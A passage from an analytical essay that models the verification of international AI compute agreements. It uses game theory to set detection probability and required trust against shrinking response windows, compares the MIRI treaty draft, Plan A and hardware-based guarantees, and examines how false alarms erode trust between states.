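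q = 1 − e^(−mw).

A country that learns of a breach in time must still decide whether to restart its own programme. Restarting brings it P and continuing to wait brings it S, so it will restart only if P is larger than S. The same condition makes a state in an assurance game want to breach when its rival does. It holds in Gan's example, where restarting recovers strategic control worth 1.2, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, and adds development costs and danger of 0.8. A state that would rather wait than race would comply even if it expected its rival to breach, but its threat to restart in response is not credible.

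Two limits then determine whether an agreement is possible. With these payoffs, monitoring must have at least a 0.7/2.2, or 31.8%, chance of detecting a secret advance to deter it. If the response window is 12 months, this requires a detection rate of about 0.032 a month, at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breach. Such weak monitoring is enough because successful cheating raises a country's payoff by only 0.7, while getting caught cuts the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

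Both countries must also prefer a monitored agreement to a race. Mutual compliance is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 for each finding per month. Neither country will therefore accept a monitoring level above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible when deterring cheating requires no more monitoring than this.

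### Deterrence leaves a need for trust

Gan tests deterrence by checking whether a country would comply if it were certain that its rival would. He doesn't calculate how confident the country would need to be for the agreement to hold. Putting his payoffs into the formula for required confidence gives the figures below, which are only as reliable as the payoffs.

| Detection probability | T′ | S′ | Required confidence |
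|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.20 | 0.60 | none is enough |
| 31.8% | 2.50 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.32 | 0.76 | 57% |
| 50% | 2.10 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 80% | 1.44 | 0.92 | 7% |

Gan finds that both countries prefer the lowest level of monitoring that can support cooperation, because it costs the least. But at that level, cheating and complying are worth exactly the same to a country whose rival complies, so the smallest doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. Raising the detection probability from 32% to 40% would catch only slightly more cheating, but it lets the agreement hold even when a country thinks there is a 43% chance that its rival will breach.

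The least costly monitoring also does little to stop a country that cheats anyway. With a 32% chance of detection, a secret advance succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% with a 12-month window would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for in Gan's example.

Both countries may still race, however good the monitoring is. A country that expects its rival to breach gets P if it also breaches and S′ if it complies, and S′ is below P unless detection is certain. Mutual advancement therefore remains an equilibrium at every level of monitoring in the model. Gan writes that his result "establishes existence, not unique selection of cooperation". He adds that if the countries expect to race even after accepting a workable proposal, that expectation can prevent the agreement.

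Compliance becomes risk-dominant at a higher detection probability than the one that first makes it possible. C − T′ must exceed P − S′, which simplifies to

q > 1 − (C − P)/(T − S).

With Gan's payoffs, the threshold is 42%. Between 32% and 42%, an agreement can hold, but two countries with no particular reason to trust each other would be safer breaching it. In experiments by Dal Bó and colleagues, subjects mostly abandoned cooperation in games like this once they had some experience.

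### Verification and the fear spiral

Better detection can also make each state more confident in its rival, because it deters some rivals that would otherwise cheat. The earlier fear spiral (μ = 0.1, d = 1, M = 0.9) shows how much this can matter, since it ended with every state breaching.

Now suppose each side has a 50% chance of detecting a breach in time to respond. The expected gain from exploiting a complying rival falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so committed violators fall from 11% to 6% of possible rivals. The other states have less to fear, because they can respond to a breach half the time. Fear still makes some of them breach, but the spiral stops with 13% of states breaching instead of 100%.

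In this example, the spiral does not stop if the detection probability is below about 31%. This is close to Gan's 32% only by coincidence, since the payoffs are different. Just above 31%, the spiral stops with about half of all states breaching, and at 40% it stops with 21% breaching. A small improvement in verification can therefore prevent collapse if it raises the detection probability past the threshold, but otherwise it does not change whether the agreement collapses. Universal breach remains an equilibrium here, as it does in Gan's model.

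### Why the response window shrinks

Gan's title refers to a problem that arises even if both countries comply. Neither becomes more capable during a pause, but both keep adding chips and data centres. A country that begins to cheat in the second year therefore has more computing power than it had at the start, and needs less time to gain a decisive advantage.

Gan measures the follower's response window by how long a secret programme would take to catch up with the paused leader. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's work, which he calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as there is less left to learn, so at the start of a pause, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. In Gan's calibration, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A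 follower that complies for a year before it starts cheating therefore needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and one that complies for two years needs 5.74.

An inspection standard that was adequate when the countries signed can therefore become inadequate even if neither does anything wrong. Gan gives the example of a rule that inspectors must find any breach within a year. If the follower started cheating in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, the inspectors would have met the standard, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

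With a shorter window, the same monitoring is less likely to detect cheating. The countries can compensate by paying for more monitoring, up to 0.056 findings a month. In Gan's example, that maximum is enough only if the window is at least 6.89 months, and the window is shorter than that after month 18.9. Gan holds the leader's own window at 12 months throughout.

The next table converts this into the confidence an agreement needs, using the formula with his payoffs. It assumes that both countries have the follower's window and can restart as soon as they learn of a breach. The third and fourth columns assume the most monitoring that either country would pay for.

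| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Detection probability | Confidence required to comply | Confidence required to sign and comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 49% | 36% | 72% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 43% | 47% | 79% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 38% | 65% | 88% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 33% | 94% | 98% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 27% | none is enough | none is enough |

Neither country's intentions change between the first row and the last. In the fourth column, the agreement can survive a 64% chance of a breach at the start, but only a 6% chance by month 18. Compliance stops being risk-dominant after about seven months, and after month 18.9 each country would cheat even if it were certain that the other was complying.

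The fourth column applies to countries that have already signed and paid. Each would pay at most what it gains from mutual compliance for monitoring, and at that price a country with any doubt about its rival would do better not to sign. If the countries choose less monitoring, they keep more of the gain, but each needs to be more confident before complying. The last column gives the lowest confidence at which a country would both sign and comply, with monitoring set at the level that minimizes it. At the start, that level is about 0.0375 findings a month, with a detection probability of 36%. In this example, verification makes an agreement possible where none was before, but only between countries that already trust each other a good deal.

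The results also change if the leader keeps the 12-month window that Gan gives it. At month 18, with monitoring at 0.056, the follower needs 92% confidence to comply and the leader only 42%. The follower has more reason to cheat because its breach needs to stay hidden for only 7.1 months. The agreement fails if either side lacks the confidence it needs.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and forecasts about AI, raises a related concern in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). It warns that an international agreement could leave large amounts of compute not being used to advance capabilities, and that progress could be very fast if the agreement dissolved.

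In a compute agreement, whether the window shrinks over time depends on what the parties limit. Gan's pause limits research but lets the stock of chips grow. If the parties also stopped adding chips, the follower would need as long to catch up in month 24 as in month 1, so the window would not shrink. This works only if neither side can build up chips in secret, so inspectors would have to look for hidden chips as well as forbidden training.

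### What lengthens the agreement

Cheaper monitoring makes more difference than any other change Gan tries. Halving its cost lowers the confidence needed to sign and comply from 72% to 49% at the start, and from 88% to 59% at month 12. It also keeps cooperation possible through month 31.8, when his game stops applying because the 36-month pause is due to end before a secret programme could catch up. If the cost doubles, no agreement is possible even at the start.

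A delay in responding uses up part of the window. If a country needs one month to restart its programme after learning of a breach, cooperation is possible only until month 14.8, instead of month 18.9. If it needs two months, the limit is month 10.9. A delay matters more as the window shrinks. At month 12, with monitoring at 0.056, a one-month delay raises the confidence a country needs to comply from 65% to 82%.

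Gan also considers an agreement in which both countries commit to the same safety research and that research is verified. In his simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause by 32%. Applying this cut to the game's 10% risk raises C from 2.5 to about 2.6 and extends cooperation to month 25.5. With monitoring unchanged, the confidence required to comply at month 12 falls from 65% to about 52%. In the earlier case, safety research raised T by making a lead safer to pursue, which made an agreement harder to keep. Shared research raises only C because Gan assumes that a country that breaches the agreement loses the benefit of the programme. If a violator could keep what it had learned, T would rise too, and some or all of the advantage of sharing research would disappear.

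Penalties would also make cheating less attractive. Gan assumes that a violator caught by its rival gets P, the payoff it would have had without an agreement. If it also lost something worth F, perhaps through sanctions, T′ would fall by a further qF. With Gan's payoffs, a 20% chance of detection isn't enough to deter a breach, but it would be if the penalty were worth at least 1.3. Fetter similarly argues that a relatively low standard of verification might be enough for nuclear disarmament if states have the collective will and military ability to punish violators, or believe that the advantage from cheating would not last.

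### None of the inputs is an estimate

Gan writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and that the other national values in the game are illustrative too. He also chose the cost of monitoring. With that cost fixed, small changes in the stakes greatly change the last date for cooperation. That date is month 18.9 if the leader expects 50% of the control in a contested race, month 10.8 if it expects 55%, and month 2.9 if it expects 60%. As the leader's expected share rises, the follower has less to gain from the agreement and is more tempted to break out.

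The response window comes from judgments about the United States and China. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted. Gan chooses his model's parameters to match a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. If the follower instead had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, no agreement would then be possible at any date.

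A more basic assumption is that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader's frozen position. But if the leader waits out the full 36 months and then restarts, it still reaches the most advanced level of AI in the model first, at month 39.6, because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from and its own research is much slower. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the follower's breach in this example gains it nothing decisive. The model's deadlines therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it against its rival before either reached that level.

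The result also depends on how dangerous a race is. The game's risks of 10%, 20% and 40% are much milder than those in Gan's own simulations, where a race that starts at the beginning of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a completed pause 2.3% of the time. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after a breach, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breach. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. If Gan instead lowers the risk of full-speed development from 75% to 25%, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, and cooperation is possible only until month 0.1. A greater shared danger therefore doesn't always make an agreement easier to enforce.

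Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a state's security. For example, inspections could reveal where a country's data centres are, which would help a rival attack them. This exposure would lower the country's S, so it would need more confidence in its rival. Gan's model also assumes that every finding is true and public, and that restarting fully restores the race that would have happened without an agreement. If restarting recovered only part of the lost position, S′ would be lower and detection would deter less.

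No one has measured the detection probability for a real agreement either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) as the size of data centre that others could detect. It acknowledges that this figure comes from a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest facility that could be found, and that there is little research on active concealment. It also does not specify what response would follow the discovery of a violation. In the formula, q covers response as well as detection, because a violator still gets T if the other government finds the breach but cannot respond.

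Nuclear arms control did not settle on a general number for the confidence required either. Fetter could not say whether one hidden weapon or a hundred would be a significant violation, or whether a day or a year would count as timely warning, because that depends on how hostile the world is when states disarm. He proposed instead to find out what inspectors and intelligence agencies could achieve, and then ask what political conditions and safeguards would make that enough.

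## What confidence could the proposed compute agreements give?

In the formula, the required confidence depends on the chance that the other side will find a breach and respond in time. Proposals for compute agreements mostly give other figures, such as the size of secret data centre that inspectors could find or how long a violator would need to overtake everyone else.

This section compares three quite different proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until they can build it safely. Plan A, which AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040* (July 2026), would have the United States and China keep building AI at a controlled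 pace, in data centres that each side can inspect, and put off superintelligence until 2040. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, proposes fitting each chip with a secure processor that can prove to other countries what the chip has done or will do.

### Chips that nobody declares

The MIRI draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps chips perform), slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. To stop governments from training in secret, the draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Each government has 120 days to find these groups, consolidate them and submit a register, which it then updates at least every 90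 days. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any of these groups within 12 hours from an international airport.

A party to this treaty has to believe that its rival's register is complete. Scher and colleagues think that finding a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy, and that finding one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The table compares these judgements with how long a cluster of each size would take to complete a training run. The times extrapolate from their estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and assume that larger clusters are equally efficient. The last column is for a run of 10^27 FLOP, the assumed size of a serious attempt to overtake a rival.

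| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | exempt from declaration | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | difficulty begins around here | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | easy | 3 hours | 4 months |

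A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the treaty's limit in 12 days, so inspectors would have little chance of catching the run in progress. But that run would fall well short of breakout, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. The same cluster would need 32 years for a breakout run, so the main threat is a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips.

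Whether such a site could stay hidden is disputed. *How to Catch a GPU* accepts the figure of 10,000 only for sites that nobody tries to conceal. It cannot rule out that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden. The second estimate is the relevant one for a government worried about a committed violator, which would try to conceal its site.

Electricity use might reveal a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart's report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. It notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state might power such a site covertly. A site with 10,000 chips would draw about 13 megawatts, and the report estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. The amount of computation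 chips perform per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, the same computing power will need about a quarter as much electricity after three years.

Governments would therefore also rely on people. Scher and Thiergart list spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, and think these methods could be ready in less than a year. They say the methods would add confidence, but don't estimate how much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms, some of them aimed at covert projects, and ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. A government can use this list to choose its methods, but not to calculate how likely they are to work.

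The exempt devices are a smaller worry. A violator could try to train a frontier model by linking millions of ordinary computers, but Plan A estimates that training just one would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

A violator may also have begun building secret facilities before the agreement was signed. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they recognise how ASI would affect the balance of power between states. Each year without an agreement therefore gives a party more reason to doubt its rival's first declaration, and monitoring every new chip as it leaves the factory would not reveal chips diverted earlier.

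### How much a hidden stock could achieve

Plan A is designed to keep the number of hidden chips too small to matter, since some will stay hidden. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia would help to trace the rest. Even in the worst case, where a government has hidden the other 1.5% and is using them to train military AI, the group calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

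The 98.5% describes the resources a cheater would have, not the probability of detection, so it affects T and S. If a hidden project is likely to fail, a party gains little by cheating and loses little when its rival cheats.

Scher and colleagues point to the choice that a suspicious government would face. It might have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds ASI despite the agreement against the risk of ending the agreement and building ASI itself. Let x be the probability that the rival has a hidden project and that it succeeds before anyone stops it. If an unsuccessful project does no harm, staying in the agreement is worth (1 − x)C + xS, while leaving openly starts a race worth P. Staying is better as long as

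x ≤ (C − P) / (C − S).

With the assumed payoffs C = 10, P = 4 and S = 0, a government does better to stay in the agreement as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will cheat and succeed is below 60%. If S is −12, the limit is 27%. Even a government that was certain its rival was cheating would do better to stay if it thought the hidden project had only a 10% chance of success. Plan A therefore requires very little trust in the rival, but it does require trust in the estimate of how slow a hidden project would be.

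That estimate depends heavily on algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. In the table, a hidden site with 10,000 chips needs about three years for the largest run. After three years of progress at the historical rate, a run of the same quality would need one twenty-seventh of the computation, and the site could finish it in about six weeks.

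The two plans respond in nearly opposite ways. The MIRI draft restricts research that advances towards ASI. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which makes it harder for any of them to hide a breakthrough but also lets a covert project use each new idea. Plan A also includes rules to slow algorithmic progress. A commenter on the announcement reports that one of the plan's authors has since agreed that most of the slowdown must come from regulation rather than openness.

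The plans also differ over how much computing power to leave in legitimate hands. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, which keep growing. Another commenter suggested destroying much of the world's chip stock and the factories that make it, so that anyone who abandoned the agreement would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips, which give little advantage under Plan A, might give a large one if everyone else had disarmed.

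The parties cannot fully avoid this trade-off. If they keep their chips, a state that openly quits can race almost at once, as Scher and colleagues concede of their own draft. If they destroy the chips, open breakout becomes slow but a hidden stock becomes more valuable. A government that mainly fears sudden withdrawal should prefer fewer chips, while one that mainly fears a secret programme may prefer more.

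The commenter who proposed destroying the chips guessed that espionage would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project. If the other side could respond in time, a 70% chance of detection would lower the required confidence from 67% to 20% with the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, or from 89% to 50% if S were −12. The estimate is one person's guess about a world where governments had already destroyed their own chip-making equipment.

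### What the declared chips are doing

A party also has to know that chips in declared data centres are not doing forbidden work. Counting the chips isn't enough, because the same chips can serve an old model or train a new one. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that checking only totals, such as the computation used for a training run, would probably not be enough either. If Anyone Builds It's *Chip Use Verification*, an article from a treaty draft closely related to MIRI's, lists more intrusive methods, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

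An agreement would need fewer inspectors if chips could report on themselves, but such chips would take time to develop. Astral Codex Ten puts the delay for Plan A's monitoring technology at one to two years. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand covert cheating by a capable state, so their draft gathers chips into inspected sites first. In Gan's example, where computing power keeps growing during a pause, cooperation fails after 18.9 months. An agreement that waited for the better technology could therefore fail before the technology was ready.

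Aarne and Petrie give one explicit detection probability, though only for one step in making the chips. They propose that an international body test one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. For 5,000 devices the chance is over 99%, and for 100 it is about 10%. These figures hold only if the testers recognise a compromised device. Aarne and Petrie's other proposed checks include continuous oversight of the factories and random assignment of devices to customers, so that nobody could be sure of buying a compromised batch.

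Training a large model on tampered chips would take many of them, so sampling would probably catch a state that tried. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device, which the sample would miss 99.9% of the time. The thief could then start from the most advanced model in existence instead of training its own. Plan A's defence is to limit its data centres' connections so severely that copying a model out would take decades, and to search people for storage devices as they enter and leave.

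No such measure can recover models that developers have already released. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded their proposed training limit by mid-2025, and accept that governments cannot stop people from using the open ones. Their draft agreement instead limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. But at the chip speed they estimate, 16 H100s would reach that limit in about ten weeks, and a cluster of that size does not have to be declared. To have confidence in the agreement, a party must therefore believe that modest changes to existing models are not dangerous, whether or not it trusts its rival.

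### Evidence or enforcement

Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements based on verification from those based on rulesets. In the first kind, a chip provides evidence of what it has done, and other governments have to notice a violation and act on it. In the second, the hardware itself blocks work that breaks the agreed rules.

The difference matters because the detection probability counts only breaches that are both found and acted on in time. Suppose inspectors would find 80% of breaches, but their government would act in time on only half of those. The detection probability is then 40%. With the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, the required confidence is also 40%, compared with 13% if the government always acted in time. Hardware that refuses forbidden work needs no decision from the other side. A violator would first have to defeat the protections or find chips without them. Even a state that openly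 left the agreement could not immediately use all its chips to race.

Rulesets create a different fear that somebody else could control the chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. They would require consensus among approving states before the rules change, and keep a baseline ruleset as a fallback. In case the blocs distrust the hardware itself, they suggest putting two security processors on each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure that protects the comparison. Without such safeguards, a state that complied might find its chips locked while a violator had secretly unlocked its own, and S would be lower than under an agreement with no hardware controls.

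Neither kind of agreement controls chips made without the secure processor. Aarne and Petrie would register existing stocks and ask intelligence agencies to look for secret ones, so the hidden 1.5% in Plan A remains a problem for them too.

Under the MIRI draft, if a state is found to be working towards ASI, other governments begin with diplomacy and sanctions and may go on to disrupt the project by other means. The procedure could fail earlier, at the inspection stage. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, approves challenge inspections, in which a suspected site is inspected at another party's request. The draft requires consensus for "proactive" decisions, and if approving an inspection counts as one, either government could block a search of its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, however, and a refusal would itself be suspicious.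 *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related criticism of Plan A, objecting that it explains in detail how to make computing power visible but contains no procedures for making decisions.

### When inspection makes a state less safe

Coe and Vaynman argue that transparency can threaten a state's security, which also explains why some agreements never get signed. If one state needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

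The earlier payoffs show how exposure could cancel the benefit of inspections. With C = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, a 50% chance of detection lowers the required confidence from 67% to 33%. But if the inspections also showed the rival where to strike, making betrayal so much worse that S fell to −12, the required confidence would return to 67%. The state would then be no more willing to comply than without inspections, even though inspectors would still catch half of all breaches.

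For compute, the first reply is that the location of a large data centre is rarely secret. Scher and colleagues say that many of the largest are publicly reported and that intelligence agencies probably know where the others are. If so, inspectors would reveal little that a rival planning an attack did not already know. This reply is good for the largest sites but weaker for smaller military facilities, which might be the ones a government most wanted to protect.

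Consolidating chips in a few places reassures a government about open violations but may make it more worried about secret ones. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that consolidated chips are easier to disable if their owner breaks the agreement. This lowers T for a state that cheats in its declared data centres. But a state that cheats with hidden chips could disable its rival's declared chips while keeping its hidden ones, which lowers S for the state that complied.

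The work done inside a data centre is more sensitive than the data centre's location. The MIRI draft would make governments submit all the code and data for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and would share information about those runs with the US and Chinese governments. It limits exposure by supervising and logging access and by forbidding inspectors to remove storage devices, but an inspector who reads the code may still remember a useful idea. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that any such system requires some trust, since each side must rely on the other's initial declarations, on the monitoring equipment and on the other not using inspections to spy. Engineers are trying to reduce what inspectors need to see. The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* puts the privacy of AI users first among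 its most important properties.

### When uncertainty keeps the peace

Baliga and Sjöström make a different case against inspections. In their model, a larger power may attack a small power that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction. The small power can refuse inspections, which leaves its opponent unsure whether it is armed. This can keep the peace when the small power doesn't know whether its opponent is fearful or greedy, because a fearful opponent might attack if it had proof of the weapons, and a greedy one might attack if it had proof that there were none.

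As a simplified example, suppose a greedy opponent attacks if it thinks the chance that the state is armed is below 30%, and a fearful one attacks if it thinks the chance is above 70%. If both think the chance is 50%, neither attacks. An inspection would move the estimate to 0%, in which case the greedy opponent would attack, or to 100%, in which case the fearful one would.

A government that was behind in AI might reason in the same way. If inspectors proved that it had no secret programme, a greedy rival would learn that racing ahead was safe. If they found one, a fearful rival would race to catch up.

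The argument applies only partly to compute agreements, because a rival that suspects a secret programme also doubts that the other side is complying. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a secret programme, it can be at most 50% confident of compliance. With the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, it needs to be 67% confident to comply itself, so it breaches. Ambiguity could preserve an agreement only if the rival was fearful and needed 50% confidence or less, and such a rival would be fairly easy to reassure.

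A compute agreement needs proof that nobody is exceeding the limits, but it does not need to reveal how good a country's existing military systems are or how it plans to use them. A state could therefore prove that it has no forbidden training programme and still leave a greedy rival unsure what it would face in a conflict. The kind of hardware Aarne and Petrie propose could in principle confirm that a chip had followed the rules without disclosing what else it computed. However, they expect existing commercial designs to have important security limitations, and think distrustful states may need to design new physical protections together.

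## What does a false alarm do to trust, and can trust recover?

Inspectors can miss a breach or report one that never happened. An unexplained rise in a data centre's power use might come from a forbidden training run or from a fault in the cooling system. A government told of the rise has to decide how much less to trust its rival, and whether it still trusts that rival enough to comply.

### How much an alarm should lower confidence

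Suppose a government is 90% confident that its rival is complying, and that an inspection has a 50% chance of catching a rival that is breaching and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about one that is complying. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 900 comply, and 45 of them set off a false alarm. The other 100 breach, and inspectors catch 50 of them. An alarm therefore comes from a complying rival in 45 of 95 cases, so the government should lower its confidence from 90% to 47%. A clean report comes from a complying rival in 855 of 905 cases, so it should raise the government's confidence from 90% to 94%.

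This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If b is the confidence before the inspection, f the false-alarm rate and q the detection probability, the confidence after an alarm is

bf / (bf + (1 − b)q).

An alarm multiplies the odds that the rival is complying by f/q, which is one tenth here. A clean report multiplies them by (1 − f)/(1 − q), or 1.9.

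In Gan's example of a verified pause, a country needs 36% confidence to comply at the start and 65% after a year. An alarm that leaves it 47% confident would not end the agreement at the start, but it would a year later. (The detection probability in that example has fallen to 38% by then, so an alarm is slightly weaker evidence. It leaves 54%, which is still too little.)

The same alarm does more damage when there was less trust to begin with.

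| Confidence before | After a clean report | After an alarm | Enough if 36% is required? | Enough if 65% is required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 91% | yes | yes |
| 95% | 97% | 66% | yes | barely |
| 90% | 94% | 47% | yes | no |
| 80% | 88% | 29% | no | no |
| 70% | 82% | 19% | no | no |

A government that is 70% confident could comply under either requirement if there were no alarms. To keep complying after one alarm, it would need to start at about 85% confidence under the first requirement and 95% under the second.

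False alarms are also hard to avoid over the life of an agreement. If each side inspects the other four times a year, there is a 71% chance of at least one false alarm within three years, even if both comply throughout.

Clean reports can rebuild confidence, but slowly. After the alarm in the example, confidence needs two clean reports to get back above 65% and four to get back above 90%. This works only if the government keeps complying. If it breaches, a rival that was willing to comply will breach too, and inspectors will then find breaches whatever the rival originally intended.

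### When the rival knows about the alarm

Suppose state A's inspectors raise a false alarm about state B. State B knows it has complied, so it learns nothing new about state A's intentions from the alarm itself. But if both know that state A needs 65% confidence in state B's compliance to comply itself, state B can work out that state A's confidence is now only 47% and that state A will breach. State B therefore breaches as well.

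An alarm that state A is willing to overlook can have the same effect. Suppose state A needs only 36% confidence to comply, but state B thinks A is equally likely to need 36% or 65%. State B still puts the chance that state A is a willing complier at 90%, but it now expects A to comply only if A needs 36%, which gives a 45% chance that A complies. If state B needs more than 45% confidence to comply, it breaches, and state A has to breach too if it can foresee this.

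State A could keep the alarm to itself, which would prevent state B from breaching in anticipation. But if state A then acted on the alarm, state B would see a breach with no apparent cause and conclude that state A was probably a violator. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call uncertainty about what the rival has observed "misunderstanding", to distinguish it from "misperception", which is a mistake about what the rival has done.

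Two governments can also misunderstand each other even when they see the same event. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that most Americans thought US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a serious escalation. Neither side could easily tell how the other had interpreted it.

### Recovery, permanent breakdown and cycles

In their survey, Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that one mistake can lead to very different outcomes depending on who knows about it. Two states play the game repeatedly, taking turns at moving first while the other responds. The responding state sometimes mistakes a compliant first move for a breach, but it always recognizes an actual breach. Each state is permanently either a willing complier or a committed violator and cares only about the current round.

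With payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a first mover complies if it is at least 40% confident that its rival is willing. Suppose both states are willing, each starts out 90% confident that the other is, and the second mistakes the first's opening move for a breach.

If both states see the false alarm, trust recovers. The second state's confidence in the first falls to 8%, so it breaches, both in reply and when it moves first in the next round. The first state knows why, so these breaches don't make it more suspicious. When the first state's turn comes again, it complies, and the second state will almost certainly read the move correctly. Violators never look compliant in this model, so once the second state sees compliance, it knows that the first state is willing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two willing states always end up cooperating under these conditions.

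If only the second state sees the false alarm, the breakdown can be permanent. In the second round, the first state sees what looks like a breach. Its rival might be a violator, might have misread the opening move, or might have complied and been misread. Both kinds of mistake are rare, so the first state's confidence in its rival falls to 15% and it breaches in the third round. The second state expected this breach from a willing rival as well as from a violator, so its suspicion does not change and it breaches again. From then on, willing states and violators behave alike, so neither state learns anything more about the other.

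The proof of this result assumes that false alarms are rare enough for an alarm to be convincing. If the false alarm rate were 5%, the first state would still be 47% confident after the second round that its rival was willing to comply, which is enough for it to try complying again. The trap also depends on states ignoring future rounds. A state that valued them might comply once to find out whether its rival was willing, even if it expected to lose by complying in that round.

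In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Cycles of Conflict* (2014), short memories make cooperation break down and recover repeatedly. Each state knows only what it saw in the previous round, as if new leaders took over every time. When these leaders see a breach, they don't know whether the breakdown began in the previous round or long before. As more rounds pass, it becomes more likely that an accident has caused a breakdown at some point, so a breach is weaker evidence of the rival's intentions. Eventually a willing state's confidence rises above the threshold, and it complies even though it has just seen a breach. If its rival is also willing, cooperation resumes until the next mistake.

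The table applies their formulas to two willing states with the same payoffs and the same 90% starting confidence.

| False-alarm rate | Confidence after a false alarm in the first round | Rounds from one fresh start to the next | Share of rounds in breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 2 | 7% |
| 1% | 8% | 8 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 78 | 4% |

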